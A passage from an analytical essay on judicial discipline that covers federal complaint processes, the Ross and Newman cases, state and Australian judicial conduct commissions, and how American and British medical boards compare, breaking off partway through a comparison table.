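Law clerks see more of a judge's private behaviour than anyone else in the courthouse. They are usually recent graduates who work closely with one judge and depend on that judge's good opinion for their next job. In 2025, only two judicial employees of any kind filed complaints under the Act.

Aliza Shatzman, who runs a non-profit organisation that helps clerks, explains in Above the Law why clerks seldom complain about judges. Clerks have no legal protection against retaliation, they seldom have a lawyer, and they see that complaints rarely lead to discipline. Some think they have reported a problem when they have only told a workplace official, who need not act on it. A separate dispute procedure for employees can move a clerk to another judge but cannot penalise the judge or award compensation. Shatzman thinks clerks overestimate the danger of retaliation,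 but the fear still deters them from complaining.

Shatzman compares the three complaints that clerks filed in 2023 with the judiciary's workplace survey of that year, in which 106 clerks described mistreatment that she considers actionable. The comparison is rough, because several clerks may have described the same judge and nobody has investigated their accounts. Shatzman is also campaigning for a change in the law. Even so, if only a quarter of the 106 had a valid complaint, about nine in ten of those clerks did not file one. The Breyer committee could not have found these unreported cases, because all but one of the cases it examined began with a complaint.

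In Georgia, former clerks of district judge Eleanor Ross came forward with concerns about sexual activity in her chambers, which led to a complaint and a special committee. Arnold's *Discipline Upheld For Fed. Judge Who Had Sex In Chambers* (2026) reports that the misconduct included sex within earshot of her staff and an affair with a law enforcement officer. The Associated Press's *Judge disciplined for sex in chambers and lying to investigators apologizes* (2026) adds that she had lied to the investigators.

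The Eleventh Circuit's council gave Judge Eleanor Ross a private reprimand in February 2026 and withheld her name. The Judicial Conference's committee upheld both decisions in May. The council had justified the light penalty partly by citing her "otherwise exemplary service". The legal scholar Arthur Hellman objects to that description in *Chief Judge Pryor's Non-Order in the Eleanor Ross Judicial Misconduct Proceedings* (2026), noting that the special committee had itself been troubled by her lack of engagement in civil cases.

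In June, four former clerks told the council that the three-sentence apologies they had received did not meet its conditions. Chief Judge William Pryor wrote to Ross, she sent new letters, and he closed the matter the next day. One of the new letters apologised for a false accusation she had made against a clerk. Hellman argues that only the council could decide whether she had complied with its order. If Pryor had opened a new complaint and then dismissed it in a formal order, his decision would have gone to the council for automatic review. He sent a letter instead, so no such review took place.

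The council also left out the names of the judges on the special committee. Donahue found that 16 of 26 final orders since 2015 had named the committee members, and that this order was the first since 2021 to omit them. Without the names, it is hard for outsiders to check whether the investigators were friends of the accused.

### Pauline Newman and the charge of harshness

Pauline Newman's case raises the opposite complaint, that judges have been too hard on a colleague. Newman joined the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that specialises in patents and trade, in 1984 and has written more than 300 dissents. In 2023, when Newman was 95 or 96, Chief Judge Kimberly Moore suggested that she retire or take a lighter caseload, and Newman refused. CBS News' *Supreme Court declines to take up suspended 98-year-old judge's bid to hear* describes what followed.

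Moore opened a complaint against Newman herself, citing Newman's health problems in 2021, a fainting episode in 2022 and long delays in her work. Moore then investigated it on a committee with two other judges of the same court. The committee told Newman to undergo neurological tests, hand over medical records and give an interview. Newman supplied reports from two doctors of her own, but these did not satisfy the committee. In September 2023 the judicial council, which consists of the court's active judges, suspended her from hearing cases for a year. It renewed the suspension in 2024 and 2025.

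Newman's lawyers argue that her colleagues have in effect removed her from office, which only Congress may do. They also accuse the other judges of trying to silence a frequent dissenter. The council has answered that she could end the suspension by cooperating. Much of the legal dispute is therefore about whether a suspension is still temporary if the council can renew it every year that she refuses. A one-year suspension for refusing a medical examination seems to fit the Act, but renewing it indefinitely comes much closer to removal, even though she keeps her title and salary.

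Both sides could be partly right about the judges' motives. A judge who falls behind leaves more work for her colleagues, so Newman's colleagues had a reason to act apart from her dissents. The judges in the Georgia case had no such reason, because clerks bore most of the harm. Peers may be stricter about conduct that burdens them than about conduct that harms other people. Two cases cannot establish this, especially when one concerns disability and the other misconduct. But the Newman case does show that a severe penalty is not proof of independence, because the judges who imposed it had an interest in the outcome.

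The Breyer committee recommended in 2006 that chief judges send suitable complaints to another circuit. Chief judges seldom do this, and they transferred three complaints in 2025. Newman had long asked for an evaluation by judges from outside her court. The Judicial Conference's committee rejected her appeal in February 2024. A federal appeals court held that the Act bars some of her constitutional claims, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026.

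In August, Chief Justice John Roberts moved Newman's case to the Eleventh Circuit, whose council had privately reprimanded Ross six months earlier. Roberts's order became public only in October (Perez, 2026, *Oldest federal judge, 99, gets new shot at proving whether or not*). *Uncertainty Surrounds Judge Newman's 11th Circ. Transfer* (Kass, 2026) reports that lawyers see a chance of a neutral evaluation but worry about how open the proceeding will be. A House Republican has introduced a bill to limit such suspensions (Law360, *Newman Saga Prompts Bill To Limit Judicial Suspensions*). The legal battle was still going on in mid-November (Lidgett, 2026, *Judge Newman's Former Atty Has Moved From DOJ To USPTO*), more than three years after the Federal Circuit's council first stopped Newman from hearing cases.

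## Judicial conduct commissions that include outsiders

Every American state disciplines its judges through a permanent body of judges, lawyers and members of the public, usually called a judicial conduct commission. Until the 1960s most states relied on impeachment, recall elections, or formal requests from the legislature to the governor. These methods were slow and political, and the only penalty was removal. California created the first commission in 1960, and the other states followed.

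### Who sits and who decides

Most commissions have between seven and eleven members. The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, recommends twelve, with equal numbers of judges, lawyers and members of the public. Arizona's commission has six judges, two lawyers and three public members, according to the Phoenix television station ABC15. On a simple majority vote, the six judges could decide any case without the support of the other members.

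In most states, judges also make the final decision about penalties. *A Study of State Judicial Discipline Sanctions* (Gray, 2002) found that a court, usually the state supreme court, did so in every state but one. The court could make the penalty heavier or lighter than the commission wanted. Arizona's supreme court has said that it gives the commission's view great deference, while Utah's has said that it gives none. Outsiders probably have the most influence over complaints that the commission dismisses early, since those do not normally reach the court.

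Alabama was the exception. One body of judges, lawyers and other appointees investigates complaints there, and a separate Court of the Judiciary, which includes members of the public, decides them, according to the Office of Senator Whitehouse's *Judicial Ethics 50 State Survey* (2024). Gray reports that Alabama's supreme court could not reduce the Court of the Judiciary's penalties if clear and convincing evidence supported the charges. Lay members therefore had an unusually large say, but this did not guarantee severe penalties. Tribune Online's *How U.S. judges broke laws, oaths and remained on bench* describes a Montgomery judge named Hayes who kept his position despite a record of misconduct and later retired voluntarily.

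Arizona's commission sustained 150 complaints between 2006 and 2020 and dismissed 5,221, or 97.2 per cent. Its chair told ABC15 that many complaints were really disagreements with rulings, which is also how federal judges explain their low sanction rate. People outside the commission cannot check this, because it keeps most records of dismissed cases confidential and removes the judge's name from those it publishes.

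One dismissed complaint concerned Erin Otis, a trial judge in Maricopa County. ABC15 reported that for more than a year she and her staff had exchanged emails mocking defendants, witnesses, jurors and lawyers, sometimes during trials. The commission found no clear and convincing evidence that she had started any of the memes, though she had sometimes commented on the emails. She left the bench in 2020, and the commission sent her a private warning about supervising staff if she ever returned.

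ABC15 says it reviewed evidence that Otis had started one of the email chains. It also found that the commission had not interviewed the detention officer assigned to her courtroom, although one of the main allegations concerned her private contact with detained defendants. The same commission had publicly reprimanded a justice of the peace, after a 2018 complaint, for a single Facebook post that mocked a tenant. The two results are hard to reconcile, but nobody outside the commission knows how its public members voted in either case.

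### What Reuters counted

The best-known national survey of state judicial discipline is *The Teflon Robe*, a series Reuters published in 2020. Reuters reviewed 1,509 cases from 2008 to 2019 in which judges resigned, retired or were publicly disciplined after accusations of misconduct. It also counted 3,613 cases from 2008 to 2018 in which states disciplined judges without naming them. The Week's *Investigation reveals thousands of U.S. judges accused of misconduct* reports that nine in ten of the judges were allowed to return to the bench.

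Private discipline was thus more than twice as common as the public cases. In the second part of the series, *With 'judges judging judges,' rogues on the bench have little to fear*, Berens and Shiffman (2020) found that at least 38 states disciplined judges privately. Colorado had publicly disciplined four judges since 2008 and privately sanctioned 52. Cynthia Gray, who wrote the 2002 study, defended the practice to Reuters, saying that private sanctions deal quickly with judges who regret a single minor mistake and leave commissions free to pursue those who contest every step. But Reuters also found private sanctions for sexual harassment and for illegally jailing poor defendants.

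Secrecy also limits what a lay member can do. In the model of disclosure described earlier, a body becomes more open when outsiders are more likely to discover what it has hidden. A lay member who could speak publicly would make discovery more likely. But where the law forbids members to discuss a case, as Reuters says it does for commission officials, a lay member who is outvoted must also keep the case secret.

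Berens and Shiffman compared two states with similar numbers of judges and nearly identical codes of conduct. From mid-2004 to mid-2018, Mississippi publicly sanctioned 75 judges, while Oklahoma filed no misconduct charges against judges. Steven Taylor, a former Oklahoma chief justice, was proud of that record and thought it showed an ethical judiciary. Two former chief justices told Reuters that one or two judges a year had been scolded privately at the supreme court, with no official record.

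The case that ended Oklahoma's run suggests that Taylor was wrong about at least one courthouse. Judge Curtis DeLapp had jailed people for contempt over trivial matters for years. Local lawyers kept quiet because they feared he would retaliate against them or their clients and thought a complaint would be futile. In 2018, after he sentenced a woman to nearly six months for talking in court, they recruited a lawyer from 50 miles away to complain. DeLapp denied wrongdoing and resigned under a deal that ended the case and let him keep his pension and law licence. The supreme court's chief justice controlled most discipline in Oklahoma, so the state's record provides little evidence of how a commission with outsiders would behave if it made the final decision.

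Reuters counted at least 341 judges who had escaped punishment or further investigation by resigning or retiring. California, Texas and about a dozen other states have continued cases after the judge left, which federal judicial councils generally do not do. West Virginia's commission often disciplines one or two former judges a year. Its lawyer, Teresa Tarr, told Reuters that dropping such cases would be easy but that finishing them shows other judges what conduct is acceptable. A legislature could require a commission to finish these cases without changing who sits on it.

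### Why the counts do not isolate membership

IAALS's *Reuters Report on State Judicial Discipline*, a response from a legal research institute at the University of Denver, accepts that many of the penalties were far too light but disputes that the series was comprehensive. Reuters examined about 5,100 disciplinary cases over roughly twelve years, while commissions in California, New York and Texas alone receive more than 5,000 complaints a year. Reuters also did not estimate how often commissions had made mistakes, as the Breyer committee had done for the federal courts. The response's author had worked on the Breyer report and was defending a method he knew well, but the objection is sound. Reporters who look for terrible cases among tens of thousands of complaints will find some even if commissions usually decide correctly.

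The figure of nine in ten also needs careful interpretation, because removal is the right penalty for few kinds of misconduct. Some of the judges who returned to work had probably done something minor, such as overlooking a small conflict of interest, though their share is undisclosed.

IAALS points out that Reuters did not test whether inadequate penalties were more common under some kinds of commission than others. Nobody else seems to have separated the effect of lay members on judicial discipline from the effects of other differences between states. Some of those differences are large. For example, according to Gray, five states did not allow judges to be removed through disciplinary proceedings.

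Even the ranking of states depends on the measure. Between 1990 and 2001, American states removed 110 judges through disciplinary proceedings, including 41 in New York and four in Texas. But from 2005 to 2014, the number of judges disciplined each year averaged about 1 per cent of closed complaints in New York and 3.6 per cent in Texas. The periods differ, so New York may have become more lenient. It may also punish fewer judges more severely, or receive more baseless complaints. A researcher who compared the membership of the two states' commissions could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which figures they used.

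Comparing state commissions with the federal courts has similar problems. Arizona sustained 2.8 per cent of the complaints it decided over fifteen years, while federal judges imposed no sanctions in the year to September 2025. The outsiders on state commissions may explain part of this difference. But state commissions also oversee justices of the peace and municipal judges, who have no close federal equivalent. Many commissions also employ investigators. The Texas commission had fifteen staff positions in 2025, whereas federal complaints go first to a chief judge who also runs a court. Medical boards with larger staffs tended to impose more discipline, so staffing could also explain part of the difference.

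### What Texas changed

In November 2025, Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment that changed the membership of their State Commission on Judicial Conduct. About 62 per cent voted in favour, according to unofficial results published by Texas Policy Research. The amendment's purpose, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), was to sanction judges "more effectively". LaRowe's *What To Know About Changes To Texas Judicial Ethics Panel* (2025) reports that supporters expected more accountability and critics feared politicisation.

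| Members of the Texas commission | Before 2026 | Under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, appointed by the Texas Supreme Court | 6 | 6 |
| Lawyers, appointed by the State Bar | 2 | 0 |
| Citizens, appointed by the governor | 5 | 7 |
| May citizen members be lawyers or salaried public employees? | No | Yes |

Judges hold six of the thirteen seats, as they did before the reform. The amendment transferred two seats from the lawyers' professional body to the governor and removed the rule that kept lawyers and public employees out of the citizen seats. A governor could now fill all seven non-judge seats with lawyers, leaving the commission with no lay members. The reform is therefore a poor test of whether outsiders are stricter than judges, though it may show what happens when a politician chooses more of the outsiders.

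The State Commission on Judicial Conduct's membership has changed less than its rules. Six of the thirteen members it listed in August 2026 also appear in its *FY25 Annual Report*, including four of the governor's seven appointees.

The amendment also restricts private sanctions. The original bills would have abolished them, according to TCJL's summary, *Legislation Filed to Overhaul Judicial Conduct Commission*. The version voters approved allows them only for judges who have not had one before, and only if the complaint does not allege a crime. If a formal hearing finds misconduct, the commission must now either issue a public sanction or recommend to a review tribunal that the judge be removed or retired.

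These restrictions will complicate any comparison of the years before and after. Suppose the old commission would have sanctioned 50 judges in a year, 30 of them privately, and 10 of those 30 had already received a private sanction. If the new commission sanctioned the same 50, it would have to sanction those 10 publicly. Public sanctions would rise from 20 to 30, even though the commission was no stricter about which conduct it punished. A fair test would count public and private sanctions together and compare similar offences.

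Few results are available so far. Complaints filed from January 2026 onwards went to the new members, while the old members could work on earlier complaints until their terms expired that July. Spurs (2026) reported in *Harris County judge issued public warning after viral IT video* that the commission publicly warned the judge in November 2026 over a video of him berating an IT worker the previous March. The timing suggests that the new members decided the case. But a warning over a video that many people had already seen is weak evidence of how they treat less visible misconduct, and the old members issued public penalties too.

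### Complaints to Australian commissions

Five Australian states and territories have set up complaints bodies that are separate from the courts they oversee. South Australia has a single commissioner, and the other bodies consist mainly of people who are members because they hold another office. Their records show what happens when complaints no longer go first to the head of the accused judge's court, but they can't be used to isolate the effect of lay members.

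In *The Darkness of Sunlight* (2025), the law professor Joe McIntyre collected the five bodies' published figures for the reporting years 2017–18 to 2022–23. The Northern Territory's body began work only in 2021.

| Complaints about Australian judicial officers | Number |
|---|---|
| Received | 2,055 |
| Dismissed at the earliest stage | 1,842 |
| Withdrawn | 58 |
| Referred to the head of the judge's court as wholly or partly substantiated | 54 |
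| Sent for formal investigation | 10 |

McIntyre argues that these commissions mostly give disappointed litigants somewhere to make irrelevant or unsupported allegations. In Victoria, 45 per cent of complaints in the first five years alleged that a decision was wrong. People without lawyers made 70 per cent of the complaints in New South Wales in 2021–22. He thinks the process itself generates complaints and makes litigants slower to accept that they have lost. Because serious cases are rare, the commissions gain little experience in investigating them. He would keep the commissions but restrict them and screen complaints more effectively.

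The cost supports his case. Victoria spent A$2.658 million on its complaints process in 2021–22, when it received 163 complaints, or about A$16,300 per complaint. New South Wales spent about A$9,300 on each of its 43 complaints. These averages overstate the cost of handling one more complaint, since a commission needs staff even when it receives few complaints.

His claim that commissions generate complaints is less secure. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia has no independent commission, yet it received 639 complaints in two years, and the largest group concerned legal process and the conduct of proceedings. People who lose in court evidently complain even without a commission. In Victoria, complaints fell from 264 in the first year to 136 in the sixth, which McIntyre suggests may reflect the novelty wearing off. A commission might therefore increase complaints only temporarily.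 In Colorado, however, complaints rose by nearly 29 per cent in 2025 to 473, and only 31 went beyond initial screening, according to Colorado Politics' *Judge Justin Haeinlein*.

McIntyre also treats early dismissal as evidence that a complaint had no merit, but the commissions themselves decided which complaints to dismiss. Nobody has reread a sample of the Australian files, as the Breyer committee did with American files. His interpretation is plausible because so many complaints attacked rulings, but the categories don't show how many valid complaints the commissions dismissed with the others.

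The few complaints that got further had some effect. South Australia removed one magistrate, Simon Milazzo, after an investigation into sexual harassment. Two judicial officers in New South Wales resigned after investigators concluded that their conduct could justify removal. McIntyre concedes that sexual harassment appears to be the one serious matter that formal commissions handle better than the older informal methods. One possible reason is that court staff are more willing to complain to someone outside their own court. However, an informal inquiry ordered by a chief judge also found that a federal judge, Joe Harman, had harassed two young women, and he resigned in 2021.

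Of the 64 complaints that the commissions took further, 54 went to the head of the judge's own court. The outsiders therefore filtered the complaints but usually left the response to a senior colleague of the judge. A private conversation with that colleague may be enough for a judge who has been rude or slow, but referring the complaint this way leaves the colleague with the same conflict of loyalties that the separate body was meant to avoid.

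### When government has a hand in discipline

Judges may have reason to fear the government even when they don't need to fear their colleagues. In Victoria, the Director of Public Prosecutions complained to the state's judicial commission about Justice Lex Lasry, who had halted a criminal prosecution in March 2023. The complaint concerned his comments in court and in his published judgment. Lasry rejected the allegations but announced in February 2024 that he had "no option but to resign". The commission then ended its investigation without deciding whether the complaint was justified.

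McIntyre thinks the complaint attacked a core judicial decision and the commission should never have examined it. Victorian law requires the commission to dismiss a complaint that relates solely to the merits or lawfulness of a decision, but the commission held that this one did not. An appeal court later overturned Lasry's ruling, which suggests the ordinary remedy for a legal error was available. Prosecutors must still be able to report misconduct, and a judge can misbehave while giving a ruling. But prosecutors regularly appear before the same judges, so even an unsuccessful complaint could make other judges more cautious about ruling against the state.

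Texas has created a different route for political influence. The governor's appointees used to hold five of the commission's thirteen votes, two short of a majority, and now hold seven, a majority on their own. They include a crime victims' advocate (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Appoints Five To State Commission On Judicial Conduct*, 2026) and a serving police officer (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Appoints Deleon To State Commission On Judicial Conduct*, 2026). Both are outsiders to the judiciary and may know a great deal about how courts treat the public. But police officers and victims' advocates also have views on how judges should treat defendants, just as judges have views on how strictly their own conduct should be judged.

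In October 2025, before its new membership took effect, the Texas commission publicly reprimanded Judge Natalia Cornelio for bias in favour of a death row inmate, because of a warrant she had issued. Three judges upheld the reprimand in July 2026, according to ABC13 Houston's *Special panel upholds reprimand of Harris County District Judge Natalia Cornelio* (2026). Their agreement makes it less likely that the commission was simply punishing a judge for being sympathetic to a defendant. The same reprimand would have been much harder to trust if the governor's appointees had issued it against the votes of all six judges.

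Texas retains several safeguards against political control. The senate must approve the members, and their six-year terms are staggered so that a new governor cannot replace all seven at once. Appeals of sanctions have gone to three randomly drawn appellate judges, who can cancel or change the sanction. The commission can recommend removing a judge, but only a tribunal of justices can order it. Review by other judges protects against a vindictive commission, but it also allows sympathetic colleagues to spare a judge who deserves punishment.

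### What lay membership can be shown to change

Commissions seldom reveal how individual members voted, so it is uncertain whether lay members change decisions. A commission could test this by asking its judges and lay members to record separate opinions on the same files before discussing them. Differences in the complaints or in the number of investigators could not then explain any disagreement between the two groups.

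If lay members consistently recommended heavier penalties than other members, that would be good evidence that they see misconduct differently, but not that they are right, since they might be mistaking legal errors for misconduct. People from outside the state could then compare both groups' opinions with written standards.

The test could also show whether discussion changes anyone's mind. Lay members might begin with harsher opinions and then defer to the judges, who know the law and the working conditions of a courtroom. Adding one or two more lay members would then probably achieve little. If they kept their opinions but were repeatedly outvoted, the number of seats would matter a great deal. Arizona would be a good place to run the test because judges there have six of the eleven votes.

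## Doctors and the boards that license them

Every American state has at least one medical board, which licenses doctors and can later restrict or revoke their licences. The boards differ in size, budget and number of outside members, both from state to state and over time. Economists have used these differences to test what makes a board stricter, but they seem not to have done the same for judicial commissions.

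### From complaint to penalty

The state governor usually appoints a board's members, often after consulting the state medical association. Allensworth and Gallagher (2024), in *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, found only one state, Rhode Island, whose law does not give medical professionals a majority. Members receive travel expenses or a small daily allowance, so they fit board work around full-time jobs. A typical case goes like this:

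1. Somebody complains, and a doctor who advises the board says whether the complaint describes improper practice.
2. Investigators collect patient records and interview witnesses.
3. Another medical adviser, or a panel made up mostly of doctors, decides whether the case should go on.
4. A lawyer for the state sends the doctor a private warning or formal charges. If there are charges, the two sides try to negotiate a settlement, which the board must approve.
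5. If they cannot agree, the board or a smaller panel of its members holds a hearing. In some states an administrative judge hears the case and proposes a decision, but the board has the last word.

The state's lawyer has little leverage in settlement talks, because a doctor who refuses a deal usually gets a hearing before other doctors. Patients cannot see most of the resulting discipline. In Georgia, private letters outnumbered public penalties by about eight to one.

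Because boards rely on complaints, some of the worst misconduct never reaches them. Someone who buys opioid prescriptions from a doctor has no reason to report him. Boards could look for such doctors in prescribing records or malpractice suits, but that takes investigators. Licence fees fund most boards, and Allensworth and Gallagher argue that members want to keep those fees low for themselves and their colleagues. This gives members a motive to underfund their board deliberately, though it doesn't prove that any have done so.

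Malpractice and hospital records give some idea of what boards miss. Allensworth and Gallagher cite two reports by the consumer group Public Citizen. The first, from 2007, found that a doctor who had paid out on ten malpractice claims had only a one in three chance of board discipline. The second, from 2011, found that boards had taken no action against more than half of the doctors whom hospitals had disciplined. Malpractice payments are a poor measure of competence, but ten of them are hard to attribute to bad luck. Patients misunderstanding their treatment can't explain the hospital figure, because it counts doctors disciplined by hospitals.

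### How doctors decide a legal question

In July 2019, a three-member panel of Tennessee's medical board, including two practising doctors, had to decide whether Michael Lapaglia could go back to work as a doctor. He had pleaded guilty to two federal felonies, drug trafficking and health care fraud. He had sold prescriptions for $300 in cash, using a pad with another doctor's name on it. He needed the other name because he had given up his own authority to prescribe controlled drugs in 2014, when the same board put him on probation after an earlier drug case.

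Stephen Loyd, who led the panel's deliberations, was on his second day as a member. He had attended a two-hour orientation, but nobody had given him the statutes he was supposed to apply or told him which penalties the board could impose. He said he hoped he was "a good judge of a heart" and thought Lapaglia had a good one. The panel gave Lapaglia his licence back, with fewer restrictions than he had when he began selling the prescriptions.

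The panel also heard nothing about two other matters involving the doctor. North Carolina's public records contained an accusation that he had had an inappropriate relationship with a hospitalised sixteen-year-old. In 2013 a federal appeals court had held that he violated a suspect's constitutional rights during a forced drug search. The state's lawyer, who was meant to be arguing against him, told the panel that the doctor had done something "dumb".

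Allensworth and Gallagher chose this case because it went badly, and loyalty between doctors doesn't fully explain the outcome. Three lay members given the same thin file and half-hearted prosecutor might also have let him return to practice. Allensworth and Gallagher argue that boards are lenient partly because their members are amateurs. A jury gets instructions on the law and a list of what the prosecution must prove, while a board member usually gets a vague statute about unprofessional conduct and a duty to protect the public. The Tennessee board's policy on sexual misconduct defines the offence at some length but lets the board impose whatever penalty it thinks necessary.

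Without firmer rules, doctors on licensing boards seem to treat misconduct as a medical problem. In 1980 the American Medical Association proposed that doctors who misprescribe are dated, disabled by addiction, duped by their patients, or dishonest. The first three call for teaching or treatment, and Allensworth and Gallagher think boards still reason this way. But a course on prescribing will not do much to stop a doctor who sells prescriptions. Between 2016 and 2020 the Tennessee board found improper prescribing in 79 cases and kept the doctor in practice in 52 of them. Some of those doctors may have deserved to keep practicing, since drug companies had misled many prescribers about opioids early in the crisis.

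Kaynak and Rahman (2024), in *It Takes More than a Pill to Kill*, found that a state medical board let most doctors guilty of overprescribing opioids go on practising, even though it had to record its deliberations and post them for anyone to see. They followed cases between 2015 and 2019, when the state had one of the five highest numbers or rates of opioid deaths in the country and both legislators and reporters were paying attention.

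Kaynak and Rahman give four reasons for the leniency. Two of these, shared professional beliefs and sympathy for the colleague in front of them, depend on the board members being doctors. The other two, poor exchange of information between states and slow procedures, would hamper a board of lay people just as much, as the missing North Carolina record suggests. Kaynak and Rahman had only one board to study, so they could not measure how much stricter outsiders would have been.

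They think publicity had little effect because the public cannot tell what penalty a medical offence deserves. This fits the model of disclosure described earlier, in which outside scrutiny works by exposing offences the regulator would rather hide. Here the offence was already known, and only the penalty was undecided.

### What changes a board's rate of discipline

Law and Hansen tracked how discipline changed as boards changed, using figures for 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003 from the Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national association. They counted every penalty from a reprimand to the loss of a licence. On average, boards imposed about seven penalties a year per 1,000 doctors. Law and Hansen allowed for national trends and for differences between states in income, politics and managed care.

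Law and Hansen tested two theories. One was that politicians want what voters want, so a board under closer political control should discipline more doctors. The other was that politicians are prone to meddle on behalf of doctors, while board members care about their professional reputation, so a board left alone should discipline more. To measure political control, Law and Hansen used the Federation's labels. An "independent" board can decide discipline without consulting any other part of state government, and a "semi-independent" one is subject to some oversight, for example by a health department. Four boards were purely advisory throughout, so the estimate for independence comes from the boards that moved between the other two categories.

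| Change at the board | Estimated change in yearly penalties per 1,000 doctors | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes independent of state government | +1.66 | Only at the 10 per cent level |
| Gains one member per 1,000 doctors | +1.14 | Yes |
| Gains one full-time employee per 1,000 doctors | +0.28 | Only at the 10 per cent level |
| Outsiders' share of seats rises by 10 percentage points | +0.50 | No |
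| Starts to receive state funding | −0.06 | No |
| State starts to tax the board's revenue | −2.13 | No |

Independence appears to add almost a quarter to the average rate, but the evidence is weak. The effect appears in restrictions on licences but not clearly in removals. The evidence for an effect of size is stronger, but Law and Hansen divided penalties, members and staff by the number of doctors, so a fall in that number can raise all three ratios without any board becoming stricter. When they repeated the analysis with raw counts of penalties, boards with more members or staff still disciplined more. They also checked that a board's current features did not predict its discipline in earlier years, as they might if a longer trend explained both.

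The best estimate is that raising the share of outsiders on a board from, say, 20 to 30 per cent adds half a penalty per 1,000 doctors. Based on the published standard error, the plausible range runs from about 0.6 fewer penalties to 1.6 more. The data are therefore consistent with no effect or with an increase of a fifth in the rate of discipline.

No board in Law and Hansen's data had a majority of outsiders, and on most boards outsiders made up between 10 and 30 per cent of members. Law and Hansen understood that boards usually need near unanimity to act, which would give even a small minority some influence. Allensworth and Gallagher reply that lay members on a board run by doctors may learn to defer to the doctors. An older study by Dolan and Urban, covering 1960 to 1977, found more discipline where non-doctors took a larger part. But it didn't allow for lasting differences between boards,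 so something else about those states could have produced the result.

Law and Hansen conclude that their findings do not support the idea that doctor-dominated boards discipline less. They suggest that outside pressure had made every board more careful by the 1990s. That may be right, but doctors controlled every board in the study, so it cannot show how a board behaves when doctors don't control it.

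Simple comparisons between states are even weaker evidence. Allensworth and Gallagher cite a fourfold difference in how often state medical boards take disciplinary action, but that gap could have the same alternative explanations as any other difference in sanction rates. Even for a single state, estimates of how severe the penalties are vary by source. In the federal government's database for 2019 and 2020, 39 per cent of the 5,357 penalties that state medical boards imposed limited the doctor's ability to practise. In Tennessee the figure was 32 per cent. But when Allensworth and Gallagher read Tennessee's orders for 2016 to 2020, they classed 56 per cent of the penalties as severe. The periods and categories differ, and it is hard to rank a state when its figure can vary this much.

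### Keeping competitors out

Besides disciplining practitioners, licensing boards decide who may enter an occupation and what work only its members may do, which is the form of capture that interested Stigler. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, searched the statutes of all fifty states for boards that regulate occupations that require some education, experience or examination for entry. She left out boards that only protect a job title or keep a register.

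She found 1,790 boards, and the law required a majority of active licence holders on 1,515 of them, or 85 per cent. If a board licensed several occupations, she counted their members together, so dentists and dental hygienists both counted towards control of a dental board even though their interests can conflict. In other respects her figure is probably too low, because some boards do not let their public members vote and others leave the public seats empty for long periods. She cites an estimate that licensing costs American consumers at least $116 billion a year in higher prices. The estimate is based on how much more licensed workers earn, and some of the extra money may pay for better work.

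In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a board, made up mostly of practising dentists, that had tried to stop non-dentists from offering teeth whitening. Private dentists who agreed to shut out cheaper rivals would risk breaking antitrust law, but state bodies can normally claim immunity from it. The Court held that a board loses this immunity if a "controlling number" of its decision-makers are active in the occupation it regulates, unless the state actively supervises it.

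According to Allensworth, few states even arguably supervised their boards, so the ruling exposed most boards to lawsuits. People sued a number of them, and state officials looked for ways to protect the rest. A state can give an official outside the occupation real power to review a board's decisions, or it can reduce the number of practitioners on the board. The Court did not say exactly how many practitioners made up a controlling number. Allensworth worried that states would change the seats on paper and then use quorum and voting rules to leave practitioners in charge. Most states have not removed the practitioner majority from their medical boards even on paper. When Allensworth and Gallagher wrote in 2024, medical professionals still had a statutory majority in every state except Rhode Island.

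The ruling probably does little about leniency, the other form of capture. Antitrust law lets rivals sue a board that shuts them out, but it gives no obvious claim to patients whose complaints the board dismissed. Supervision, the remedy for shutting out rivals, might even make discipline slightly milder, if Law and Hansen are right that boards overseen by a state department punish fewer doctors.

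### Britain after Shipman

The General Medical Council, which has regulated British doctors since 1858, used to work much like an American board. Doctors elected its members, and it wrote the rules and judged the cases. A series of scandals ended that arrangement. The worst concerned Harold Shipman, who murdered hundreds of his patients. The Council struck him off only in 2000, after a court sentenced him to life in prison for fifteen of the murders.

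Janet Smith's public inquiry into the case examined the Council in its fifth report, in 2004. According to Allensworth and Gallagher, she concluded that the Council had consistently put fairness to the doctor above the protection of patients wherever the disciplinary process left room for discretion. This is stronger evidence of capture than most of the evidence about American boards, because it describes a repeated bias in favor of doctors. Smith recommended explicit standards for every stage of a case and a separate body to judge cases.

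Parliament and the government changed most of the system. Lay members now hold half the seats on the General Medical Council (GMC), and the Privy Council, which formally advises the Crown, appoints all members through open competition. Two case examiners, one medical and one lay, must agree on how to handle a complaint after the investigation. They can close a minor case with a warning or an agreed change in the doctor's practice. Serious cases go to the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, where the GMC acts as prosecutor and the doctor cannot negotiate a private settlement. The GMC still pays for the tribunal service, but the service answers to Parliament.

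A tribunal normally consists of a lawyer as chair, a lay member and a doctor, all of them paid and trained for the work. They decide whether misconduct happened, then whether the doctor is fit to practise now, and then what the penalty should be. Published guidance sets out which penalties suit which offences, and for sexual misconduct it steers tribunals towards suspension or erasure, which means removal from the register. A doctor who has been erased must wait five years before applying to return, and only two of the thirteen who applied in 2019 succeeded.

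Doctors still sometimes hold the majority on a tribunal. In the six months before the lockdown of March 2020, people who were not doctors had a majority in 108 of 152 cases, and doctors had one in most of the others. Comparing the two kinds of panel would be a good way to test whether doctors are softer on doctors. Both apply the same law and guidance, so any leniency should show in the penalties, provided that nobody assigns panels according to how serious a case is.

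### Whether the British system is stricter

Allensworth and Gallagher classified 264 disciplinary cases from Tennessee (2016 to 2020) and 218 from the British tribunals (2019 and 2020). They called a penalty severe if it stopped the doctor practising, even temporarily.

| Measure | Tennessee | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Severe penalties, all classified cases | 56% | 88% |
| Severe penalties, sexual misconduct | 67% | 95% |
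| Severe penalties, fraud | 63% | 89% |
| Complaints, 2018 | 1 per 7 doctors | 1 per 30 doctors |
| Serious penalties, 2018 | 1 per 535 doctors | 1 per 1,300 doctors |
| Serious penalties per 100 complaints, 2018 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

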